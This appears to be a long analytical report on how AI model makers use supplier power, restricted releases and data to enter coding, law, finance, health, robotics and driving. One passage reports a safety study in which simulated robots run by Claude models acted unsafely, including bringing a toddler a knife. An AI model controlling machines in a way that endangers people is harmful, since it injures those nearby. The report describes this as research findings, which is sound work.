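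A year later, a similar dispute began over Cursor. Shah and Kalia of Reuters report that SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in shares. Two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November 2026 and would not provide future models in the meantime. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

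OpenAI had reason to worry because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms, which forbid using its models' outputs to train a competing model. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that a busy code editor produces a huge volume of such outputs, although nobody had accused Cursor of misusing them. IDC also expected the withdrawal to strengthen Codex by removing a leading alternative for people who wanted OpenAI's models.

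The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline in November, and on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. According to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026), the agreement includes OpenAI's newest models and stronger limits on how SpaceX can use their outputs. This suggests that OpenAI's concern about how its outputs would be used was at least partly sincere. If it had only wanted to weaken a rival to Codex, better contract terms would not have been a reason to keep supplying its models.

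Anthropic kept selling Claude to Cursor, although it had refused to sell it to Windsurf in similar circumstances. IDC suspects it did so because it rents computing power from SpaceX. If so, a company with plenty of computing power can protect its access to other companies' models, even when its own are weaker.

A model maker can also favour its own tool through prices. In January 2026 Anthropic stopped outside coding tools such as OpenCode from running on its flat-rate Claude subscriptions. People who wanted to use Claude in those tools had to pay per token instead, which costs heavy users much more.

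### When cutting off a rival pays

Suppose a supplier earns 2 on every task that a rival application sends to its model, and 6 on every task that people do in its own application. These numbers are illustrative. The rival sends 100 tasks, so the supplier earns 200 from it. If the supplier cuts the rival off and loses all of this business, it comes out ahead only if more than a third of the tasks move to its own application:

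6 × 100 × share that moves > 2 × 100

share that moves > 2/6 = 1/3

At 33 tasks the supplier earns 198 and has lost money. At 34 it earns 204.

The share of users who leave a rival code editor depends mostly on whether the editor can get another model. If it can, most users will stay and let it send their work to that model.

| What the rival can use instead | Tasks that move to the supplier's application | Supplier's profit (200 before the cut-off) |
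|---|---|---|
| No other model is good enough | 70 | 420 |
| Another model is somewhat worse | 25 | 150 |
| Another model is equally good | 5 | 30 |

Cursor's case was close to the bottom row of the table. It said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic, and those users could switch to Claude or Grok within the same editor. They could also keep using OpenAI's existing models by paying OpenAI directly. Because the volume was small, OpenAI had little revenue to lose and Codex had few customers to gain, so the one-third threshold doesn't change. Windsurf was worse off because many programmers preferred Claude, but it could still offer them Gemini.

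Open-weight models make switching easier still, since no supplier can withdraw a model that a company already runs. Cursor based one of its own models on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Open models now make up 40% of the application layer, according to SaaStr's *The Builder's Economy* (2026), which describes a survey of about 305 executives at software companies. Their share of American businesses' use is lower, at 19% of tokens and only 4% of spending, according to Menlo estimates reported by 岳. The spending share is smaller because open models cost about 13 cents per million tokens and closed ones about 70 cents. Companies evidently still pay for closed models for difficult work.

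A chip shortage can make dropping the rival more attractive, as Kaplan's second reason suggests. If other customers are waiting and would pay enough for the supplier to earn 3 per task on the same chips, dropping the rival is profitable even if none of its users move. The risk of copying also favors dropping the rival, since the supplier has to weigh the 2 it earns today against sales it may later lose to a model trained on its outputs.

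However, a supplier that cuts off one customer worries the others. Companies that saw Windsurf lose access to Claude have good reason to design their products to work with several models, which would reduce each supplier's power over them.

### Slower service and mergers in two formal models

A supplier can put a rival at a disadvantage without cutting it off completely. It can answer the rival's requests more slowly, allow fewer of them, or give its own application new features first. The rival keeps paying, and outsiders would find it hard to prove that the supplier did this on purpose.

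*The Inference Bottleneck* models this choice. It assumes a single model supplier with its own application, several identical rivals that depend on the supplier's model, and customers who choose between the applications by quality and price. The supplier gives rivals worse service than its own application when

α × m × s_U × [(1 − s_U) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is what the supplier gains by taking customers from its rivals. It depends on how much the model affects an application's quality (α), the supplier's profit margin on its own application (m), that application's market share (s_U), and each rival's share (s). The right side is the access revenue the supplier loses when rivals leave. It depends on the price of access (p), the chance that a rival enters or stays (ρ), how strongly that chance responds to service quality (η), and the quality rivals receive (q).

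As in the example of 2 and 6, the supplier has more incentive to discriminate when its own application earns high profits, and less when it charges high access prices. The formula also implies that the incentive is greatest when the supplier's application has about half the market. With a tiny share, the supplier gains little from a better reputation, and with nearly all the market it has few customers left to take. η reflects the availability of other models, since rivals that can easily switch will do so when service gets worse.

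In a two-period extension, the supplier treats everyone equally at first, so that rivals build their products around its model. Once switching has become expensive, the supplier lowers the quality of the service rivals receive to the minimum they will accept without leaving.

The paper also scores real companies, but its numbers are inconsistent. It estimates the gap between the service Google would give itself and the service it would give rivals at about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the paper's own values for Google, α times m is 0.32, and with 20 rivals the part of the formula with market shares can't exceed about 0.26. The gap therefore can't exceed about 0.08. The formula is still useful for thinking about motives. In coding, the paper found no public evidence by April 2026 that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than it gave the tools that rent its models. It suggests testing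 this by comparing speed, features and the amount of text Claude can handle at once in each tool.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* comes closer to the case for integration. It describes a market with one established developer, one company that adapts the developer's AI model for users (the deployer), and a second developer whose model arrives later. The deployer gets better at adapting the first model as people use its product, and this experience is worth less if it switches to the second.

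When the deployer learns little from experience, the first developer charges a high fee and expects to lose the deployer to a newcomer. When the deployer learns a moderate amount, the first developer keeps the fee high but withholds technical information that would also help the deployer adapt the newcomer's model. When the deployer learns a lot, the first developer charges less at first, because each use makes the deployer more likely to stay.

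A merger removes the fee between the two companies but ties them to the first model. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how strong this learning is. For example, if the merged company's experience makes next year's adaptation 10 cheaper, and a newcomer's model would be 6 cheaper to adapt for some other reason, staying with the first model saves 4. If the experience saved only 2, an independent deployer would switch, while the merged company would stay and spend 4 more than necessary. In the full economic model, a merger raises the two companies' joint profit and benefits consumers when learning is strong, but can make everyone worse off when learning is weak.

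This argument should be taken seriously for tools like Claude Code, because the people who train the model can see where it fails as a coding agent and fix that in training, whereas an outside company has to work around the fault. But the argument assumes a single deployer, so the merged company has no rival applications to harm. The other paper assumes many applications but only one model supplier. Neither paper shows what happens in a market like coding, which has several applications and several model suppliers.

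Both papers suggest that application makers are safer when their experience carries over from one model to another. A company that tests every new model on its own collection of difficult programming tasks can reuse that collection with any supplier. But if it has spent a year adjusting its instructions to one model's quirks, it loses much of that work when it switches.

### Law, finance, health and science

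Coding suited AI companies unusually well because their own engineers were expert users, programmers can quickly test whether code works, and nobody needs a licence to write it. Other professions lack at least one of these advantages.

Anthropic released a set of add-ons for its office assistant at the end of January 2026, including one that reviews contracts. Within days, shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which sell legal databases and software, each fell by more than 10% in a single day. Investors soon began to worry about other software companies too. An index of 153 business software companies had lost 23.8% by 10 April, according to 钛媒体's *2026企业软件AI发展趋势报告* (2026), a Chinese industry report. The companies' later results and orders eased the panic, and customers had not left in the numbers that investors had feared.

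Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions with summaries written by its editors. In February 2025 an American judge ruled that a start-up, Ross Intelligence, had infringed copyright by using those summaries to build a competing research tool. The developer of a general model can use the court decisions, which are public, but needs permission to use the editors' work. Lawyers remain personally responsible for what they file, and judges have fined several for citing cases that a chatbot invented. Lawyers will therefore pay for a service that checks every citation.

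Newer specialists such as Harvey, whose assistant many large law firms use, have less of this protection. Harvey started with OpenAI's models and added Anthropic's and Google's in 2025. By the end of that year, investors valued it at $8 billion. It depends on all three companies, but none can shut it down alone.

In finance, AI companies have so far needed data from specialist providers. In July 2025, Anthropic launched a version of Claude for financial companies that connects to FactSet, S&P Global and others. A bank still has to pay these providers for their data, so Claude may bring them business as well as compete with their software. The risk for the providers is that analysts stop opening their programs and come to see their data as interchangeable with a competitor's.

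The tax software company Intuit agreed in November 2025 to pay OpenAI more than $100 million over several years. Intuit gets OpenAI's models and a place for its products inside ChatGPT. It still holds its customers' past tax returns, and it promises to pay any penalty caused by a calculation error in its TurboTax program. A chatbot company could make the same promise, but it would have to be very sure that its model calculates taxes correctly.

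In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both launched health products for hospitals and for patients who want to understand their medical records. Privacy law limits which suppliers hospitals can send records to, and software that diagnoses disease may need a regulator's approval. In health care, the most immediate threat to specialist software companies may come from the company that holds the records. Start-ups such as Abridge sell software that listens to an appointment and writes the doctor's notes. In August 2025 Epic, the largest supplier of records software to American hospitals, announced a competing tool built with Microsoft. Epic did not need the best model to compete, because doctors already have its program open during the appointment.

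AI companies have released similar products for scientists. In October 2025, Anthropic released a version of Claude for biologists that connects to Benchling, a widely used laboratory record system, and in January 2026 OpenAI released Prism, a free program for writing papers. These products help with reading, analysis and writing, but a drug company still has to run experiments and clinical trials. Alphabet has gone further by designing drugs itself through Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind that works with Eli Lilly and Novartis.

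### Giving the strongest models to chosen partners

A model maker can also give its best model only to some customers. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone, but its Project Glasswing programme limited a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about a dozen partners and some other organisations that maintain important software. Mythos was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to repair them before attackers had a comparable model.

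This is a strong reason for delay, because a company can't take a model back from criminals who have already used it. But the programme also affected competition, because its partners included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, while many of their competitors had to work with a weaker model.

*The Inference Bottleneck* describes restricted-release programmes by two numbers. The first is the gap in ability between the restricted model and the public one, which the paper puts at 25% to 40% for Mythos in cybersecurity. The second is the share of paying customers without access, which the paper puts at 95%, although a dozen partners among Anthropic's more than 300,000 business customers would make it almost 100%. The gain from excluding rivals rises with both numbers. The paper treats safety as a separate question and accepts that a restricted release can benefit society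 if the model is dangerous enough. It proposes that regulators presume a restriction is about safety only if the company has met conditions set in advance.

The paper also argues that the advantage lasts as long as the company withholds the model. This holds only if nobody else builds an equally good one, as AlphaFold 3 shows. Google DeepMind published the model, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, in May 2024. Outsiders could use it only through a website that barred commercial work, while Isomorphic Labs used it to design drugs. DeepMind said it did not want to compromise Isomorphic's business. By November, Chai Discovery and a team at MIT had released similar models that companies could use commercially.

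AI companies keep some models in-house. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything as good at mathematics for several months. A company may need that time to test a model, make it cheaper to run or find enough chips to serve it. During the delay, its own staff can use the model to build products and do research, including AI research, while competitors that rent its models work with an older one.

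For ordinary business work, the delay may matter less than it seems. Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's most capable widely available model for much of the summer of 2026. In July it accounted for only 8% of spending on Anthropic's models, compared with 28% for the cheaper Opus 4.8, according to billing data in Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Most customers did not think the best model was worth its price. A security company would probably decide differently, because a slightly weaker model may miss a flaw that an attacker later finds.

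## From data centres to cars, robots and factories

Programmers and lawyers do most of their work on computers, so an AI model can take over parts of it without a robot or vehicle. Drivers and warehouse workers move things, and the internet contains few records of exactly how they do it. A company that wants to automate their work needs machines, places to run them and people to repair them. Its chips and general AI models still help, but its search queries and office documents do little to help teach a robot to pick up a cup.

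### How a robot model is built

Developers usually start with a model already trained on text, images and video. They train it further on records that pair a robot's camera images with its movements. This produces a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) traces this approach to RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in July 2023, and credits it with establishing that training on web data can carry over to controlling a robot. RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor. RT-2 was also much larger than its predecessor, but a version without the web training did very badly.

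Movement records are harder to get than web data. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* describes the usual method, in which a person steers the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times. At two minutes per attempt, 300 attempts take ten hours and cover one task on one robot. A car company can collect records with much less effort because its customers produce them whenever they steer or brake.

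Many humanoid robots use two models. As SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains, a reasoning model plans the task and a vision-language-action (VLA) model turns each step into motor commands. The planning model can run more slowly, but the VLA model has to be fast. In Helix, a system from the robot maker Figure AI, the faster model adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second.

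| Stage | What it needs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text, images and video | Web data and a lot of compute | Large AI developers, and anyone who starts from an open-weight model |
| Training on movements | Matching records of camera images and actions | Car and robot companies, and users of public datasets |
| Adapting to one machine | Examples from that machine | Whoever has the machine |
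| Testing at work | A site, safety staff and often a permit | Fleet operators and their customers |

A large AI company has its biggest lead in the first stage, but open-weight models let others skip most of the cost.

### What more driving data adds

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how driving models improve with more data and compute. The researchers worked at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, and used 447,000 hours (about 51 continuous years) of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. The models received five seconds of traffic history and predicted how the car and the road users around it would move over the next 11 seconds.

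The researchers trained 84 models of different sizes with seven different compute budgets. For each budget, they looked for the best balance between a larger model and more training examples. If C is the amount of compute, the best balance followed these rules:

model size ∝ C^0.63

number of examples ∝ C^0.44

With ten times as much compute, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of compute, it is about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model, so more of the compute goes into training on additional examples. The largest model in the study had 118 million parameters, compared with 50 billion for BloombergGPT.

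This suggests that data limits this part of driving more than compute does. But the data is not impossibly expensive. If a safety driver costs $30 an hour, 447,000 hours would cost about $13 million in wages. A competitor would also need cars with sensors, and would have to record more than 447,000 hours to select scenes as varied as those Waymo selected.

Baniodeh and colleagues then let the models drive in a simulator. They counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or less progress along its route than a human driver had. Failures fell as training compute rose, but the improvement slowed and seemed to approach a limit. The researchers suspect that this limit came partly from their dataset and the simplified scene descriptions given to the models.

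*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that a simpler model, which learned by imitating drivers, improved little beyond about 20,000 scenes. Both studies measure mostly ordinary driving, and a model soon has enough examples of that. Dangerous situations are much rarer. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so Waymo's 5.6 million miles of training data would have had roughly a one in fifteen chance of including a death. A large fleet has an advantage in collecting unusual cases, as a large search engine does with rare queries.

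The models could also learn from other people's cars. Baniodeh and colleagues removed the Waymo car's own movements from the training data and left only those of the surrounding traffic. Ten miles of this observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. But the same Waymo sensors recorded both kinds of driving, so observations from another company's cameras might be less useful.

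None of this data came from Google's search engine or from YouTube. Waymo collected it by paying people to drive.

### Learning from other robots, people and simulations

A robot hand is harder to control than a car. A driver mostly steers, accelerates and brakes, while the hand on one of Google's test robots can move in 22 separate ways. Hands also differ between manufacturers, so data recorded on one robot may not suit another.

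In October 2023, Google DeepMind and academic laboratories published more than a million recorded attempts at tasks by 22 types of robot. In laboratories with little data of their own, a small model trained on records from many robots succeeded about 50% more often than the methods those laboratories had been using. In laboratories with a lot of data, it did no better than one trained only on local records. A much larger model did benefit, and its success rate at skills that appeared only in another robot's records rose from 27% to 76%. Most of that gain disappeared when the researchers left out those records.

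Newer models need less data from each machine. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that a small model from Google DeepMind can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. This helps companies that sell models to many robot makers, because they need little new data for each robot. It also makes it easier for robot makers to switch to another model supplier.

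People can provide training examples for robots without using one. In December 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence reported an experiment in which people wore cameras while doing household tasks. Adding these recordings to the training data roughly doubled the robots' performance in situations that only the human recordings had covered. The recordings helped only when the model had already trained on many different robots and places, so they don't replace robot data. The recordings also included measurements of hand positions, which ordinary YouTube videos lack.

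A company with plenty of chips can also simulate robots. In March 2025 Nvidia said it had generated 780,000 simulated movement records in 11 hours, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstrations. Adding them to real records improved its robot model's performance by 40% over real records alone. Nvidia has a reason to promote this method because it sells the chips for it, but the result is still a clear case of compute replacing part of the physical work of collecting data.

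### Language models in charge of robots

A general model can also control a robot directly, without any training on that robot's movements. By 2024 researchers had used GPT-4 to plan the path of a robot's hand this way, though it relied on separate models to find the objects, as *An Unexpected Robot Policy* notes. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) gives a reason to use general models, which is that specialised models often fail at unfamiliar tasks because they are limited by the robots and situations in their training data.

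Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this with a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints. Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task ten times in new rooms. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

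Performance varied widely between tasks. Astra performed perfectly at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine.

Other tests found a similar division. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* compares general models on RoboColiseum, a simulated testing platform. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that on this platform, four general models beat specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model at physical tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One general model recognised a cooking pot but held it awkwardly until it received a hint to use the handles. In a small trial in *VICTR* (2026), GPT-6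 Astra planned well when controlling a robot's two arms, but specialised models carried out the movements better.

Real workplaces are harder still. Robots' Last Exam, published in November 2026, includes tests of jobs such as making milk tea and working as a cashier. Astra and Fable both scored zero on physical manipulation, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

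But general models are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot tests into one rating. In November 2026, general models held the top two places, ahead of every specialised robot model. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best general model finished one in ten, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. Playground, which evaluates robot models for their developers, calculates that the model's success rate could rise to nine in ten within a year, at about $12 per completed task, if progress since September continues, though three months is a short period on which to base such a forecast.

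Playground also found that Astra's rating was 382 points higher than its coding ability would predict, while the newest Gemini model's rating was close to the prediction. Playground suspects that some developers now train their general models specifically to control robots, but public results can't confirm this. If general models keep their lead, a company could move into robotics with compute and comparatively little robot data. Google's long experience with robots would then be worth less than it seemed in 2023.

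Speed remains a problem. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, points out that these models think slowly and that internet connections add delay. Anthropic found earlier in 2026 that general models mostly failed when they moved a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. A robot maker with a good controller may therefore have something valuable to sell to an AI company.

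### How large companies have entered

The companies in this table entered physical AI from very different businesses. Their figures come from company statements, except the humanoid shipments, which are estimates by the research firm Omdia. The figures show the scale of each business at the date given and do not measure market share.

| Company | Earlier business | Physical products | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
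| Alphabet | Search and advertising | Waymo taxis | More than 400,000 paid rides a week, February 2026 |
| Tesla | Electric cars | Driving software, taxis, humanoids | About 1.1 million users of its driving software, end of 2025 |
| Amazon | Online retail | Warehouse robots, Zoox taxis | 1 million warehouse robots, July 2025 |
| Nvidia | Chips | Computers and software for cars and robots | $2.3 billion of automotive revenue, year to January 2026 |
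| Baidu | Search | Apollo Go taxis | 3.1 million driverless rides, July to September 2025 |
| AgiBot | Robots | Humanoids | About 5,200 shipped in 2025 |

Google started its driverless car project, now Alphabet's Waymo, in 2009. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and had about 2,500 cars in November 2025. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's losses separately, but the group of newer businesses that includes Waymo lost about $4.4 billion in 2024 and $7.5 billion in 2025. Few companies without a very profitable core business could have funded such a project for this long.

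Waymo has also benefited from Google's research. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds. Waymo uses it to create scenes its cars have rarely or never met, such as a tornado. Google trained Genie on a wide range of video, so general data does help Waymo here, but the company still needs its own driving records to make the scenes match what its sensors would detect.

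In robotics, Google supplies the model and partner companies build the machines. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action (VLA) model on 10 November 2026. *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026) describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, picked loose metal brackets out of a bin and put them into the right containers. One Gemini model kept track of the job and another moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

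宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that, according to Apptronik's chief executive, the model improved greatly after a few weeks of further training and lost little of its performance on the real production line. This is good evidence that a general robot model can adapt to a factory. But the project is still a proof of concept, and 宋 notes that Google didn't disclose the number of attempts or how fast the line ran. If the 96% success rate applies to each bracket, a robot that handles 500 in a shift would fail 20 times, and a worker would have to fix the mistakes.

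Google's own tests show that these abilities are uneven. The previous model, released in July, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The new model raised the success rate for closing a toolbox from zero to 93%, but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52% of attempts (智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026)).

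Tesla, by contrast, came to self-driving as a carmaker, and its customers pay for the cars that collect its data. By early 2026 they had driven more than 7 billion miles with its driving software switched on, over a thousand times the distance in Waymo's study. This lead in miles wasn't enough for Tesla to offer driverless rides first. It only began removing safety staff from a few of its taxis in Austin in January 2026, when Waymo was already running driverless cars in several cities. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of data, because Tesla relies on cameras while Waymo also uses laser and radar sensors.

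Tesla's cars have helped its humanoid robot, Optimus, even less so far. The company can reuse its chips, batteries, motors and some of its vision software, but driving doesn't produce data on how to handle tools. In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, acknowledged that Optimus robots weren't yet doing a significant amount of useful work in its factories.

A month later, Musk's SpaceX absorbed xAI, joining an AI developer to a company that builds rockets and satellites. The driving records and Optimus stayed with Tesla, which has different shareholders. Musk can arrange for the two companies to cooperate, but Tesla's shareholders would have reason to object if SpaceX got their data too cheaply. SpaceX can use its strength in rockets more directly. In January 2026 it asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres.

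Amazon's robots show that an asset can serve a company's core business well but may help it little in other markets. In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva, whose robots carried shelves around warehouses, for $775 million. It soon stopped selling them to other retailers, a form of input foreclosure. This didn't work for long, because one of Kiva's former customers developed its own robots and founded Locus Robotics to sell them. Amazon said in 2025 that a new AI model for directing its robots would cut their travel time by 10%.

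Those robots move across flat floors that Amazon controls, so their records contain little information about city traffic. Amazon therefore bought a separate company, Zoox, in 2020 for more than $1 billion. Zoox began offering free rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025.

Nvidia avoids many of these difficulties by selling to other companies. Car and robot makers buy its computers, use its simulators and start from models it gives away. These customers collect the data and deal with the accidents. The business is growing, but automotive products brought in only about 1% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026. Nvidia also earns money when these customers rent its chips in data centres to train their models, but that revenue isn't counted under cars or robots.

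### What each company has to build again

A driverless taxi company needs permission wherever it operates. In California, one agency decides whether its cars may drive without a person inside, and another decides whether it may charge passengers. Federal safety rules were written for cars with a steering wheel and pedals. Zoox's vehicle has neither, so even with Amazon's money, the company needed an exemption before it could charge for rides.

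Some problems appear only when many machines work in the same place. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could handle a junction where the lights were out, but so many of them asked remote staff for confirmation at once that some stopped and blocked the road. A test with ten cars would probably not have revealed this. A company whose fleet has been through such an event has records that a competitor without a fleet can't easily get.

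Waymo buys cars instead of manufacturing them. It has bought them from Jaguar and works with Zeekr and Hyundai on newer ones. A fleet also has to be cleaned, charged and repaired, and Uber handles much of this daily upkeep for Waymo in Austin and Atlanta. An AI company can therefore buy manufacturing from others, though it then has to share the profit. Being able to manufacture cars doesn't guarantee success either, since General Motors could build millions of them and still gave up its Cruise robotaxis in 2024.

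Safe behaviour may not carry over either, even when the model is the same. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always acted safely when the situations were described in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the tests to provoke failures, so the results don't estimate how often accidents would happen in real homes. But a developer can't use a model's good safety record in chat as evidence that it will control a robot safely.

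### Chinese companies start with the machines

China's robot makers have the factories and suppliers that most American AI companies lack. Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Companies that supply motors, batteries and sensors for China's electric cars can also supply robot makers. In July 2025 the Chinese company Unitree introduced a humanoid robot priced at $5,900.

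Omdia estimates that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. The Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree shipped about 5,200 and 4,200, compared with roughly 150 each for Tesla and Figure AI. Many of the Chinese robots went to laboratories, schools and shows, so these figures don't mean that thousands of humanoids were doing factory work. But robots in laboratories can still produce movement records, and AgiBot has published a dataset of about a million such records.

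Chinese car makers can collect driving data as Tesla does. BYD sold about 4.6 million vehicles in 2025, and that February it began including driver-assistance software in most of its models at no extra charge. This bundling also puts huge numbers of sensors on the road. BYD can't easily carry this position into the United States, where rules issued in January 2025 ban Chinese software for connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year.

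Baidu is the closest Chinese equivalent to Alphabet, since it also expanded from search into driverless taxis. Both companies had money and AI researchers but needed partners to manufacture their cars.

The two starting points may lead to a division of labour, as in Artificial Analysis' test, where American models controlled a Chinese robot. If one model can run any robot, hardware makers will have to compete on price, and more of the profit will go to the model's developer. If good open-weight robot models become common, companies that can build reliable machines cheaply will have the advantage.

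## How often expansion into a second market succeeds

Anyone who judges from well-known products will probably overestimate how often expansion succeeds, because people tend to forget failed products. Most people have heard of Android and Internet Explorer, but far fewer remember Lively, a virtual world that Google opened in July 2008 and closed at the end of that year.

### Forty-two attacks on platforms

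*Platform Envelopment* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2007) collects 42 cases of envelopment, in which one platform enters another's market, usually with a bundle. It divides such attacks into three types.

| How the two products are related | Example | When entry is most likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Complements, which people use together | Windows and RealPlayer | Most people who use one also use the other |
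| Weak substitutes, which serve a similar purpose in different ways | Blockbuster's video shops and Netflix's DVDs by post | Supplying both together saves a lot of money |
| Unrelated products | Cable television and telephone service | The products share many users, and supplying both saves money |

A company that packages weak substitutes together needs the savings because someone who already has one will pay little extra for the other, so the company has to discount the package deeply.

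Shared users matter because they can't easily refuse a package of both products. Suppose 1,000 people value products A and T independently, with values for each spread evenly from 0 to 100. Neither product costs anything to make, and each has a single seller, who charges 50 and gets 500 customers. The seller of A then offers it only in a package with an equally good copy of T, for 100. T's customers who value A at more than 50 now prefer the package, so the original seller of T keeps only 250 customers. The seller of A sells 375 packages, and its revenue rises from 25,000 to 37,500. This assumes that the original seller of T doesn't cut its price, but Eisenmann and colleagues find that it would lose a large share of the market even if it did.

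In the July 2010 version of their paper, they judged how each attack had turned out. Four, including Microsoft's attacks on RealPlayer and Netscape, had largely or fully displaced the target. In 30, the newcomer had established itself while the target kept its position, and the remaining eight had failed or were doing badly. Langus and Lipatov report the same numbers but count all eight as failures.

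On these figures, entry succeeded in 34 of 42 cases, or 81%. But Eisenmann and colleagues drew their cases from business-school teaching materials and the business press, and they wanted to understand how such attacks work, not to assemble a sample for testing hypotheses. For 14 of the cases they had detailed records, including interviews with 120 managers. Writers have more reason to cover a success than a product nobody used, so the sample may overstate the success rate. For example, if only 40 of 100 attempts succeeded, and the press covered 80% of the successes and 15% of the failures, a researcher would find 32 successes and nine failures, an apparent success rate of 78%.

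Several of the verdicts also look different now. Blockbuster's entry into DVDs by post counted as a success, but the company filed for bankruptcy two months later. Google Reader also counted as a success, but Google closed it in 2013. On the other hand, Google's Chrome was still a small rival to Internet Explorer in 2010 but later overtook it. In two of the eight failures, the attacker ended up buying its target, as eBay did with PayPal and Google did with YouTube.

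Google made 15 of the 42 attempts and had five of the eight failures: Google Video, Buzz, Orkut, Knol and Lively. All five depended on users contributing content or interacting with one another. Google Maps and Chrome, by contrast, are useful to a person even if nobody else uses them.

### Larger samples

In *Predicting Google closures*, the writer Gwern compiled a list of 350 Google products launched before the end of March 2013, both open and closed. Google had closed 123 (35%). Allowing for the products that were still open, Gwern estimated a median life of 2,824 days, a little under eight years. Social products closed at almost twice the rate of otherwise similar ones.

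Many of these products were programming tools or minor features, so not all of them were attempts to enter a market. Closures also clustered in late 2011 and 2012, after Larry Page became chief executive and decided to concentrate on fewer products. A product can also survive without succeeding. Gwern's model gave Google+ a 79% chance of lasting until March 2018, and it did, but few people used it by then.

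Acquisitions are easier to count, but it is harder to tell whether they succeeded. *Big Tech Acquisitions and Product Discontinuation* (Gautier and Maitry, 2024) followed 329 companies that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft bought from 2015 to 2021. It found that 28% still offered products under their original names, while the products of 57.5% had disappeared. The share still using their original names was 44% for Microsoft's purchases and 8% for Apple's. AI products seem especially likely to disappear. *Trends in Big Tech's acquisition strategies* (Bottan and Gautier, 2025) found that 46 of the 56 AI products these companies acquired over the same years (82%) were gone, compared with about 61% of all acquired products. A product's disappearance doesn't mean the purchase failed, because the buyer may only have wanted the engineers or the technology.

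Most of these purchases probably weren't attempts to enter a new market. *Mergers in the Digital Economy* finds that the five companies rarely used acquisitions to expand into new segments and mostly used them to strengthen existing ones. Gautier writes in *Big Tech Acquisitions And The Ghost Products* that they also buy many companies in areas where they are trying to grow, such as cloud services and digital content.

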